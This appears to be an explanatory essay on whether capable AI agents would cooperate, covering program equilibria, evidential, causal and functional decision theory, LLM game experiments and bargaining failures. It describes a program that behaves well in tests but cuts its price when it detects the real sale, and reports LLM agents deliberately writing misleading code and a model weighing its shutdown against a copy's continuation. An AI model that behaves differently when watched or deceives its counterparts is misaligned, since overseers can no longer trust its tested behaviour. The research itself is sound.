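Reading the program A submits doesn't show B that this program will set A's price. A could show B a FairBot, run a program that always cuts, and earn 4. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each seller can change what its program does without changing what its rival sees, the sellers are back in the ordinary game, where the only equilibrium is for both to cut. Testing the program in advance is not enough, because it could hold its price in the tests and cut when it detects the real sale.

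The sellers could let a marketplace run both programs and post the prices, but they would have to trust the marketplace, as they had to trust the mediator. A chip could also certify which program a machine is running, if both sellers trusted its manufacturer. It would be similar to the separate processor that some phones use to keep a secret key hidden from the rest of the phone.

Without such a manufacturer, B might use timing to check A's hardware. It could send A a puzzle that takes 10 seconds on a known chip but at least 20 on a machine that only imitates the chip. A correct answer after 10.5 seconds would suggest that A had run the puzzle on the real chip, not in a simulation that A controlled. But A might have secretly built a machine that can imitate the chip fast enough to pass the test.

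Hotz's doubts therefore seem strongest for hostile agents that each control their own hardware and share no infrastructure. They are weaker for two sellers on a platform that can run their programs and enforce the prices.

### Seeing part of the program

Cooperation doesn't always require perfect knowledge of the other program. Suppose B's program predicts whether A's will hold or cut, is right with probability *r* in either case, and makes the move it expects from A. On average, A then earns 3*r* if it holds and 1 + 3(1 − *r*) if it cuts, so holding is at least as good when *r* is 2/3 or more.

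Duclaux and colleagues studied this kind of uncertainty by giving programs only partial information about which of the eight programs they faced. Each program held if it was confident enough that it would have held against its rival with full information. Cooperation appeared suddenly as the information improved. In one version, the programs required 80 per cent confidence. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the rival, both sides cut in every equilibrium. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full information.

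*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces program text with adjustable numbers like those in a neural network. Each player's behaviour can depend on both players' numbers. Each player adjusts its own numbers in small steps to raise its own payoff, and the players move towards cooperation if this dependence is strong enough. In the standard table, a seller that raises its own chance of holding by one percentage point loses 0.01, but gains 0.03 for each percentage point by which its rival's chance rises in response. The change therefore raises the seller's payoff if the rival's chance rises by more than a third of a point. However, transparency alone may not produce such a response. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which AI agents that could see into each other did not learn to cooperate.

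### Language models as authors and readers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether large language models can read strategic code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against one that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and program names that hinted at the strategy. When they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it still scored 84 per cent. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

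If 88 per cent accuracy applied equally to cooperators and defectors, it would be well above the 2/3 needed in the standard table. A seller that held its price would earn about 2.6, and one that cut would earn about 1.4. But people had written the test programs to play the game, not to mislead a reader. A seller that wanted the 4 for cutting while its rival holds would look for a program that cuts but that its rival's program misreads as holding.

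The researchers also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent could see the code its opponent had used last time. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' code more often than the others did, and only they regularly wrote programs designed to mislead. They still did not do much better than their opponents.

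The researchers then modelled what would happen if the more successful types of agent spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over.

These programs played ten rounds at a time, so the results don't show what language models would do in a one-shot game. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first match. In the later prisoner's dilemma matches, the agents wrote simpler programs, many of them variants of tit-for-tat, that responded to the opponent's moves in earlier rounds.

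## Would agents that reason alike cooperate without any agreement?

Suppose A and B can't read each other's code, sign a contract or expect to meet again, but each knows that the other is an exact copy of itself. They run separately on the same information, and each sets its price once. If they make no random choices, their prices will match, so both will earn 3 or both will earn 1. But A can't change B's price, so the argument for cutting still seems to apply.

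### Playing against a copy

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players in this position should cooperate, and called the idea *superrationality*. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* simplifies a game Hofstadter played by letter with friends and colleagues. Twenty people each reply C or D without consulting one another. Writing C earns each of the other 19 players $2, while writing D earns the writer $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by writing D than by writing C. But everyone gets $38 if they all write C, and only $5 if they all write D.

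Hofstadter reasoned that if all the players are rational and have the same information, they will all reach the same answer, just as schoolchildren do when they divide 507 by 13. Each player can therefore ask which shared answer would be best, and that is C. (The "super" refers to the whole group, as in "superorganism", and not to unusual brilliance.)

Someone who favours D can accept most of this. If all rational players reach the same answer, that answer may be D, and a player who works this out will expect everyone to get $5. The two sides disagree about whether a player may choose between the two outcomes in which everyone answers alike, as though the others' answers would change with its own.

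The philosopher David Lewis connected this dispute to an older puzzle called Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

Lewis (1979) argued that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In the standard table, A gets 3 if B holds, plus 1 if A cuts. B's holding corresponds to the million, and the extra 1 to the thousand. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch. For Lewis, it doesn't matter whether the replica chooses before or after the original, or whether anybody uses it to make a prediction, so the other seller can take the predictor's place. Lewis called the dilemma "two Newcomb Problems side by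 side", one for each prisoner. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects this description, and other critics object that players in the two puzzles know different things. The comparison at least requires the sellers to be similar, since A's choice is no guide to what a stranger will do.

### How similar is similar enough?

Evidential decision theorists treat their own choice as evidence about everything else and choose the action that would be the best news. Suppose A thinks B will act as A does with probability *p*, whichever action A takes. If A holds, its expected payoff is 3*p*. If it cuts, its expected payoff is *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, so holding is better when *p* is above 2/3.

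| Chance that B acts alike | A expects if it holds | A expects if it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 67% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

The arithmetic is the same as for a program that predicts its rival's move and copies it, but in that case A's program actually affected B's price.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes psychological twins who each get an extra $1,000 for defecting and $1,000,000 if the other cooperates. An evidential decision theorist would cooperate there even if *p* were only slightly above 1/2.

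It also depends on what B does when it doesn't act like A. The calculation above assumes that B does the opposite. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar they were to their opponents. The models more often assumed that an opponent that didn't act like them would simply defect. On that assumption, A earns 1 by cutting and 3*p* on average by holding, so *p* only needs to be above 1/3. In both cases, A gives up 1 by holding and gains 3 if B holds, so holding is better for A only if it raises the probability that B holds by more than 1/3.

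Two sellers can therefore make the same choice very often without having any reason to cooperate. If seller A knows that 95 per cent of sellers cut their prices whatever happens, it will usually match its rival by cutting, but holding its own price would give it no evidence that the rival will do the same.

Better information can also remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and tells each player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The postal worker's reports are almost always right, so the player's own choice provides almost no further evidence about the others, and even an evidential decision theorist defects. The player would also defect if told that all 19 would cooperate. When every player hears a forecast, most of them defect, and all would have done better without it. Very capable agents might often know this much about each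 other. They could avoid this outcome by committing to cooperate before learning what the others will do.

### The causal decision theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it causes and treat the other agent's action as fixed. They accept that two copies will make the same choice, but say that A's choice doesn't affect B's. Cutting earns A 1 more whether B holds or cuts, so A doesn't need to know what B will do.

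Their standard example is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. Learning that you were going to refrain would be good news, because it would suggest that you don't have the lesion, and people without it rarely get the cancer. But refraining can't remove a lesion, so a smoker who gave up for this reason would lose the pleasure and gain nothing. Causal decision theorists think that a seller makes the same mistake when it holds its price because holding would be good news about its copy. Some evidential decision theorists answer that a smoker who has noticed her craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and that refraining gives her no further evidence against it.

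Evidential twins earn 3 each and causal twins earn 1, which seems to count strongly against the causal view. Lewis answered the equivalent argument about Newcomb's problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* by pointing out that whether the million is in the box is already settled, so nobody is choosing whether to have it. Similarly, a seller that held its price against its copy got 3 when it could have had 4 by cutting, and a seller that cut got 1 when it would have had 0 by holding. The first seller earned more because its rival also held, but only the second made the best choice given what its rival did. Causal decision theorists can add that some situations reward bad reasoning. If a predictor paid people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, that wouldn't make it a rational way to choose.

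Many philosophers find this persuasive. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes and about 20 per cent favoured taking one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) was not persuaded. He imagined a universe whose two halves match, so that whenever he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and wrote that it isn't true causation but is just as good for making sure that things get done. He also complained that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own argument.

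### Choosing for everyone who runs the same reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares want a rule that recommends cooperating with a copy but doesn't recommend giving up harmless smoking. Their *functional decision theory* treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and recommends whichever output would lead to the best result. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, if A and B compute the same function, its output can't be "cut" in one place and "hold" in the other. A therefore compares only the case in which both hold, worth 3 to it, with the case in which both cut, worth 1, and it holds. But the lesion doesn't compute anybody's decision, so a functional decision theorist expects the same risk of cancer whether or not she smokes, and she smokes.

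Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by arguing that the two cases differ even by a causal decision theorist's own standards. She would gladly commit to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor studied her, because this would make the million more likely. But she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this wouldn't make the cancer less likely.

But if the function's output is "hold", that output is logically necessary, so to consider cutting, A must work out what would follow from something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has satisfactorily explained how to do this, and call it the main drawback of their theory. They hope the problem is only technical, since mathematicians can reason about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also concludes that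 something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed.

This gap matters most when the sellers are similar but not identical. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) assumes that a rival whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated with the agent's own will cooperate with probability 0.8 when the agent cooperates. With the standard payoffs, and if the rival is also 80 per cent likely to match a cut, holding the price would earn 2.4 on average and cutting it 1.6. But if two companies have trained different neural networks, it isn't clear what would make 80 per cent the right number, or when the networks count as computing the same function. A functional decision theorist cuts its price against a causal decision theorist, because the two don't share a decision function.

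### Paperclips against human lives

Cooperation of this kind doesn't require the agents to care about each other or to want the same things. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. People can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which wants to turn the substance into paperclips. He chose an alien opponent because people who hear the usual story about two suspects can't help sympathizing with the other suspect, even when told to pretend to be selfish.

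Each unit in the standard table would be worth a billion lives to the humans and one paperclip to the machine. Most people would much rather save four billion lives and leave the machine with nothing than save three billion and let it have three paperclips. The machine would just as readily let everybody die for a fourth paperclip. But both sides prefer 3 units to 1, and the calculation with *p* is the same for paperclips as for lives. If the machine cooperates, it is only because it expects more paperclips that way.

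The two sides do need to choose actions based on their payoffs in the same way. That is easiest to imagine when the payoff table is symmetrical, because each side then faces the same problem with payoffs in different units. If one side has more options or more to lose, it may be unclear which of its actions corresponds to the other's "cooperate".

### Would better reasoners think alike?

Some writers on AI risk expect that superintelligences will automatically be similar enough to cooperate. They argue that poor reasoners make different mistakes, but that any given goal and situation has one best action. As agents get better at finding it, their methods should become more alike. Each could then predict the others from its own conclusions, and they could reach a bargain without communicating. On this view, planning to betray the others wouldn't work, because if betrayal were the better method,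 every superintelligence would discover it and they would all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Intelligent agents would plausibly converge on beliefs about facts, since wrong predictions expose false beliefs. But a causal and an evidential decision theorist can agree on every fact about the two sellers, including the payoffs, the probability that they will make the same choice and the lack of any influence between them. They then make the same predictions, yet the causal theorist cuts its price and the evidential theorist holds. Watching more games wouldn't settle the dispute, because it would show that evidential twins earn more, which causal decision theorists already accept. Anyone who claims that there is one best action, and that intelligence will find it, is assuming that one side is right.

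Even if all superintelligences converged on one decision theory, it might be causal decision theory. Each would then know that the others reason exactly as it does, and they would all still undercut each other.

The argument about betrayal works only for agents that already know they are alike down to the final step. Otherwise, A has the most to gain when B wrongly believes they are alike, because A can then cut and earn 4. As with programs, giving matching answers in tests beforehand wouldn't be enough, because B needs evidence about the final decision, and A has a strong reason to fake it.

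The evidence from today's language models is mixed. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models differed more from one another in games of cooperation than in games of competition.

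### Seeing only how similar the rival is

Similarity can also give causal decision theorists a reason to cooperate, if it affects what their rival does. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023), each player submits a policy that selects an action based only on a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A player that changes its policy also changes the number that the rival's policy receives, so it causally influences the rival's action.

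One of their examples uses the standard table. Each policy holds if the difference it receives is no greater than its threshold. That difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, there is no gap and both policies always hold. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. A's policy then cuts whenever its error is above 0.8, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and B's policy cuts whenever its error is above 0.9, which happens 10 per cent of the time. A gains 0.2 from its own cuts and loses 0.3 from B's, so it earns 2.9 instead of 3.

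Mutual undercutting is still an equilibrium here, and so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1, with less cooperation at lower thresholds. With the right measure of difference, policies that receive only one number can sustain all the outcomes that are possible when programs read each other's code, including unequal ones. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in games like this one, no equilibrium with unequal payoffs can be among the best available if the measure meets a few natural conditions. One condition is that no policy counts as more similar to a given policy than its own copy does. If A were earning less than B, it could do better by submitting a copy of B's policy. Under these conditions, the sellers would not have to argue over who gets the larger share.

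The researchers also trained neural networks on a more complicated dilemma, in which cooperation is hard to learn. When pairs of networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, they ended up at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents, which taught it to cooperate with similar policies and defect against different ones. Of these 28 pairs, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. On average, the networks' payoffs were a little over halfway between those for full defection and those for full cooperation. The networks became somewhat less cooperative as they adapted to each other. The researchers warn that practice against random opponents may not teach a network to recognize a trained rival that will defect.

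The number given to the policies was reliable because the researchers calculated it correctly. Kundu and colleagues tested language models that were simply told how similar they were to their opponent. They gave nine models similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose.

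Some models cooperated for no good reason. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the researchers said they had calculated them from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100 per cent they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. A rival could exploit models like these by quoting a high score.

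Models may also cooperate with copies because they care about them. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026), three models chose how to divide tasks and credits with another model in a simulation that shut down any model that ran out of credits. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that its "continuation" could have 10,000 extra credits, but almost never when the researchers called the same copy a "fork". In another version, the researchers told the models that they would repeat the test many times and judge each model by its average credits. This should encourage a model to cooperate with copies whose behaviour it can predict, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative. Only Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its copies over other models. So a model being kind to its copies doesn't show that an agent with a simple fixed goal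 would be.

### Would a causal decision theorist choose to change?

A causal decision theorist that expects to play against copies of itself has good reason to change how it decides before it is copied. Oesterheld describes a player who learns that a powerful being will copy her tonight. Tomorrow she will play the 20-person game against the copies for a thousand times the usual stakes. If she does nothing, they will all defect and get $5,000 each. If she hypnotizes herself today into cooperating, the copies will inherit the change and everyone will get $38,000. Her action today causes what the copies do tomorrow, so she can see the benefit without treating her choice as evidence.

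She would also want to change before a predictor studied her. But she has no reason to become more cooperative towards a copy that already exists, or in response to a prediction already made, because she can no longer affect either. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious flaw in causal decision theory, since an agent who follows the theory would choose to abandon it for future dilemmas but keep following it in any that have already begun. Some causal decision theorists accept this implication and say that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

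Suppose seller A follows this advice and rewrites itself on Monday. If its rival is a copy made on Tuesday, both hold their prices and earn 3, but if the copy was made on Sunday, both cut and earn 1, even if their choices are just as certain to match. If another company built the rival separately, A would gain by becoming more cooperative towards it only if the rival could detect or predict the change and would hold its price in response. Two causal decision theorists that met once and couldn't detect or predict such changes in each other would have no reason to make them, so both would cut.

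## What can still keep very capable agents from a deal that all prefer?

When the two sellers undercut each other, they earn 2 between them instead of 6. Optimists about superintelligence think that losing 4 is enough reason to expect a deal. They argue that a deal could settle whatever a fight would, with smaller losses, and the two sides could share what they saved. If two AIs disagree about who would win a war, at least one of them is wrong, so they could simulate the war, or fight it over one per cent of the universe, and agree beforehand to accept the result. If neither trusts the other's promises, they could build a common successor. In the optimists' view, nobody has to know today which method the AIs would use, because agents much cleverer than people, with a great deal to gain, would presumably find one.

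Governments have the same reason to settle their disputes, yet they still go to war.

### Why a better deal nearly always exists

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational governments would fight when they could agree to the likely result and avoid the losses of war. In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives them at least $31 each.

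More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the damage war does to A and B. A expects *p* − *a* from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so both prefer a deal to war if it gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total damage, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to it. Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like.

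The optimists are right that a better deal nearly always exists, so many familiar explanations of war are incomplete. Neither the lack of a world government to prevent war nor a country's hope of gaining from war explains why the two sides failed to find a deal they both preferred to fighting. Fearon thought only two explanations were really convincing. Each side may have reason to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength or resolve, or one side may have reason to break the deal later.

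### Why asking doesn't help

Suppose A doesn't know how much war would cost B. In Fearon's $100 game, war still costs A $20, but it costs B either $10 or $40, and A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is $40. War is therefore worth either $40 or $10 to B. A makes a single offer, and B accepts anything at least as good as war.

| A offers B | If war costs B $10 | If war costs B $40 | A's average |
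|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | B accepts, A keeps $60 | B accepts, A keeps $60 | $60 |
| $10 | B fights, A gets $30 | B accepts, A keeps $90 | $66 |

A does better on average with the low offer, which leads to war 40 per cent of the time. In a war, A expects to get $30 and B expects to get $40. Both would have preferred to split the money equally, but each made the best choice it could with what it knew.

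B could tell A that a war would cost B only $10. But B would say the same if a war would cost it $40, because A would offer B $40 instead of $10 if A believed the claim. A therefore learns nothing from it.

Fearon found this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, because they knew Russia had reason to make it whether or not it would fight. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had been almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so.

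A government can make its claims more believable by doing something a less determined government would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, but this may itself raise the risk of war. Better reasoning would help a government estimate how much its rival would lose by fighting, but it would also help the rival disguise this.

### What else can go wrong

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), extends Fearon's list to AGIs. He assumes that each agent chooses whatever gives the best average result by its own goal, given its beliefs. Leaving aside a few cases he considers implausible, he argues that such agents can reach an inefficient outcome only in these three ways:

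| What blocks the deal | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A underestimates B's willingness to fight | A safe way to prove private facts |
| Inability to commit | The two sellers' one-shot game | Binding promises that depend on the other's promise |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers in Chicken each expect the other to swerve | Better proofs and promises help but aren't enough |

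An inability to commit can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose A and B share a mine that will yield 100 tons of metal this year and 100 next year. In a war, each side would lose the equivalent of 20 tons, and the winner would get all the metal from then on. A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year, but B is building a weapon that will reduce this to 20 per cent next year.

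If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 tons. If it waits, B can demand all of next year's metal, because a war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to A. B can offer A at most this year's 100 tons now, so A attacks. B expects 40 tons from this war. Both would prefer a deal giving A 140 tons and B 60, but B would have to hand over 40 tons next year, when it would no longer have any reason to. If B could bind itself to hand over those 40 tons, or not to finish the weapon, there would be no war.

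Clifton's other example is a holy site that two countries can't divide. They could draw lots for it, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts, but the losing country would have no reason to accept the result. Powell (2006) concludes that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Fearon doubts that many disputes are over indivisible things, since governments can usually offer money or concessions on other issues.

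Greater capability should help most with problems of commitment and private information, for instance by letting AGIs inspect copies of one another. But Clifton gives several reasons this might not happen in time. An agent that stops to build a more transparent successor could fall behind its rivals, and AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another. Even much later, an agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. Partial progress could make matters worse, because agents whose threats are more believable may make more of them.

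Spite, or liking to see a rival suffer, can leave agents with no deal that both prefer to conflict. In Fearon's $100 game, if each player counts every dollar the other gets as a loss of 50 cents, the range of deals that both prefer to war shrinks from $30–$70 each to about $43–$57. If each counts it as a loss of a full dollar, no such deal remains, as with the sellers that cared only about their lead. An agent with a simple fixed goal feels no spite, by definition, but Clifton warns that training could produce spite if it rewards agents for beating their opponents rather than for doing well.

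### A sale that should happen but doesn't

Private information can prevent a deal even if nobody can threaten anybody. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. In their main example, each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other.

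Suppose the buyer and seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If both wrote their true values, every worthwhile sale would happen. But a buyer who values the object at 0.6 does better to write 0.4 if the seller is honest. Its chance of buying falls from 60 to 40 per cent, but the average price it pays falls from 0.45 to 0.3. Its average gain rises from 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The seller has the same reason to overstate its value.

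The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game:

- The seller writes two-thirds of its value plus 1/4.
- The buyer writes two-thirds of its value plus 1/12.

If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

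To find the total loss, let *d* be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. The probability density of *d* is 1 − *d*, so if every worthwhile sale happened, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Sales with *d* below 1/4 don't happen, so the actual average gain is the integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Dividing 9/64 by 1/6 gives 27/32, so the traders get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Only 9 out of 16 worthwhile sales happen, but the ones that don't happen would have produced the smallest gains.

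Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other way of bargaining does better on average in this example. They also proved that when the two values vary continuously over overlapping ranges, no method can produce every worthwhile sale and no others. This assumes that either side can refuse to take part and that no outsider contributes money. Their proofs cover every possible method because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both traders tell a coordinator their true values and the coordinator exaggerates them as the traders would have.

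Rewarding honesty is expensive, which is part of the difficulty. One could charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither could then improve its price by lying, but each would receive the entire gain from the sale, so someone else would have to provide a subsidy equal to that gain, 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

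Their traders already reason perfectly, so more intelligence would not recover the lost sales, but a different situation might. If the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile sale, because the only such sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. According to *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987), co-owners can also divide an asset efficiently if none of them owns too large a share. For example, two equal partners can each state a value between 0 and 1, and the one who states the higher value can buy the other's half for a third of that higher value. Since neither knows whether it will buy or sell, the temptations to exaggerate and to understate cancel out.

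### Disclosure with conditions

The traders could also recover the lost sales if they could prove what the object was worth to them. Agents that can prove private facts often choose to. The strongest army proves its strength to get a better deal, the next strongest does the same so that nobody mistakes it for a weaker one, and eventually rivals take silence as a sign of weakness.

However, an agent may be unable to prove its strength without also revealing something its rival could exploit. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) imagine a country whose army may be strong or weak, and which has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't risk a surprise attack without knowing which, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also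 discover the weak point, so a strong country keeps them out. If the rival then thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a poor offer, the strong country refuses, and they go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses its owner's private facts only if the other side's device will also disclose and has bound its owner to the agreed deal. The country would admit inspectors only if its rival had bound itself not to attack the weak point. Similarly, a buyer could prove that an object was worth 0.6 to it only to a seller whose device would prove the seller's value and sell at the midpoint between the two values.

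DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with devices for demonstrating private facts and binding themselves can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could expect if the others united to punish it. This includes efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders could not reach. But the agents must be able to demonstrate the relevant facts and bind themselves completely. They must also start with the same probabilities for one another's private facts, which AIs from different developers might not do. The researchers present the result as an upper limit on cooperation and acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities. The devices would also have to be genuine, which is as hard to guarantee here as for programs that set prices.

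### Too many good deals

Even if the agents can prove everything and bind themselves to anything, they still have to agree on one deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, distinguish pure coordination failures, where the agents want the same result but their choices don't match, from bargaining problems, where each prefers a different deal. Two friends who must meet in New York without having chosen a place face a coordination problem. Rival AIs usually face a bargaining problem, and interacting repeatedly or being able to read each other's code can make it harder by turning more outcomes into equilibria.

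In the earlier example, one AI wanted red paperclips, the other wanted blue ones, and they had metal for 100. Red could expect 56 clips from war and blue could expect 24, so both would prefer any deal that gives red between 56 and 76 and blue the rest. Red might propose 70 for itself and 30 for blue, to match their chances of winning. Blue might propose 66 for red and 34 for itself, to divide the metal saved by avoiding war equally. Both proposals are reasonable. But if red has bound itself to accept no less than 70 and blue no less than 34, they need metal for 104 clips, so they go to war. Red can then expect 14 fewer clips than it demanded, and blue 10 fewer.

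Clifton mentions an idea of Yudkowsky's for agents with different standards of fairness. Blue can sometimes accept less than it considers fair, but only so often that red does no better on average than under the split blue considers fair. For example, blue could accept red's proposal with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise fight. Red would then get 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 56 = 65.8 clips on average, slightly less than the 66 that blue offered. Red gains nothing by insisting on its proposal, and the two avoid war most of the time. But some risk of war remains if neither gives up its standard of fairness.

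### Racing to commit

Agents that can bind themselves may also be tempted to do it too early. In Fearon's $100 game, war is worth $30 to each player. Suppose each can ask for $40 or insist on $60, and if both ask for $40, they share the remaining $20.

| | B asks for $40 | B insists on $60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks for $40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A insists on $60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will ask for only $40, A can expect an average of $48 from insisting and $46 from asking for $40. If B thinks the same about A, both insist and get $30 each.

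If A can bind itself to insist before B has done anything, and B sees this, B's best reply is to take $40. So each wants to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents who choose purely by expected consequences may rush to make commitments, sometimes with disastrous results. He means agents that don't care how their present options came about, even if someone's earlier malice produced them. An agent with a simple fixed goal fits this description, and its rival knows that pride won't stop it from accepting $40 from a bully.

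Agents can race to commit first only because they can make binding promises, the same power that could have stopped the two sellers from undercutting each other. Predicting a rival can also be a disadvantage, because an agent that foresees its rival's commitment has reason to give way to it. An agent might therefore do better to commit before thinking about its rival at all, but that is also when it is most likely to make a demand incompatible with its rival's.

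An agent could instead adopt a policy of never giving in to demands that a rival made only to exploit it. If rivals knew this, they would gain nothing by making such demands. But two agents with this policy might still disagree about which demands count as exploitation. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* defends a more confident view, but in April 2025 its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

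An AI might make its first commitments, or inherit them from its developers, before it is clever enough to stay out of a race to commit first. This could happen even if any agent clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to stay out.

### Making failure cheaper

Agents that can't rule out a clash might still agree on a way to lose less if one happens. Clifton describes *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2021, as a safeguard against incompatible commitments. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

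Suppose the two players in the $100 game send representatives to bargain for them. The players agree that if both representatives insist on $60, they will destroy $10 and draw lots for the remaining $90 instead of going to war. Each player can then expect $45 from a clash instead of $30. But if the representatives take this into account, the agreement creates another prisoner's dilemma. Each representative will always insist, since it gets $60 instead of $50 if the other asks for less and $45 instead of $40 if the other insists.

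So each player must also instruct its representative to bargain exactly as if a clash still meant war. The representatives then make the same demands as before, and only the result of a clash changes. Each player gains $3.75 on average if the representatives would have clashed one time in four, and loses nothing if they would never have clashed. The improvement is safe because the players don't need to know how often their representatives would clash.

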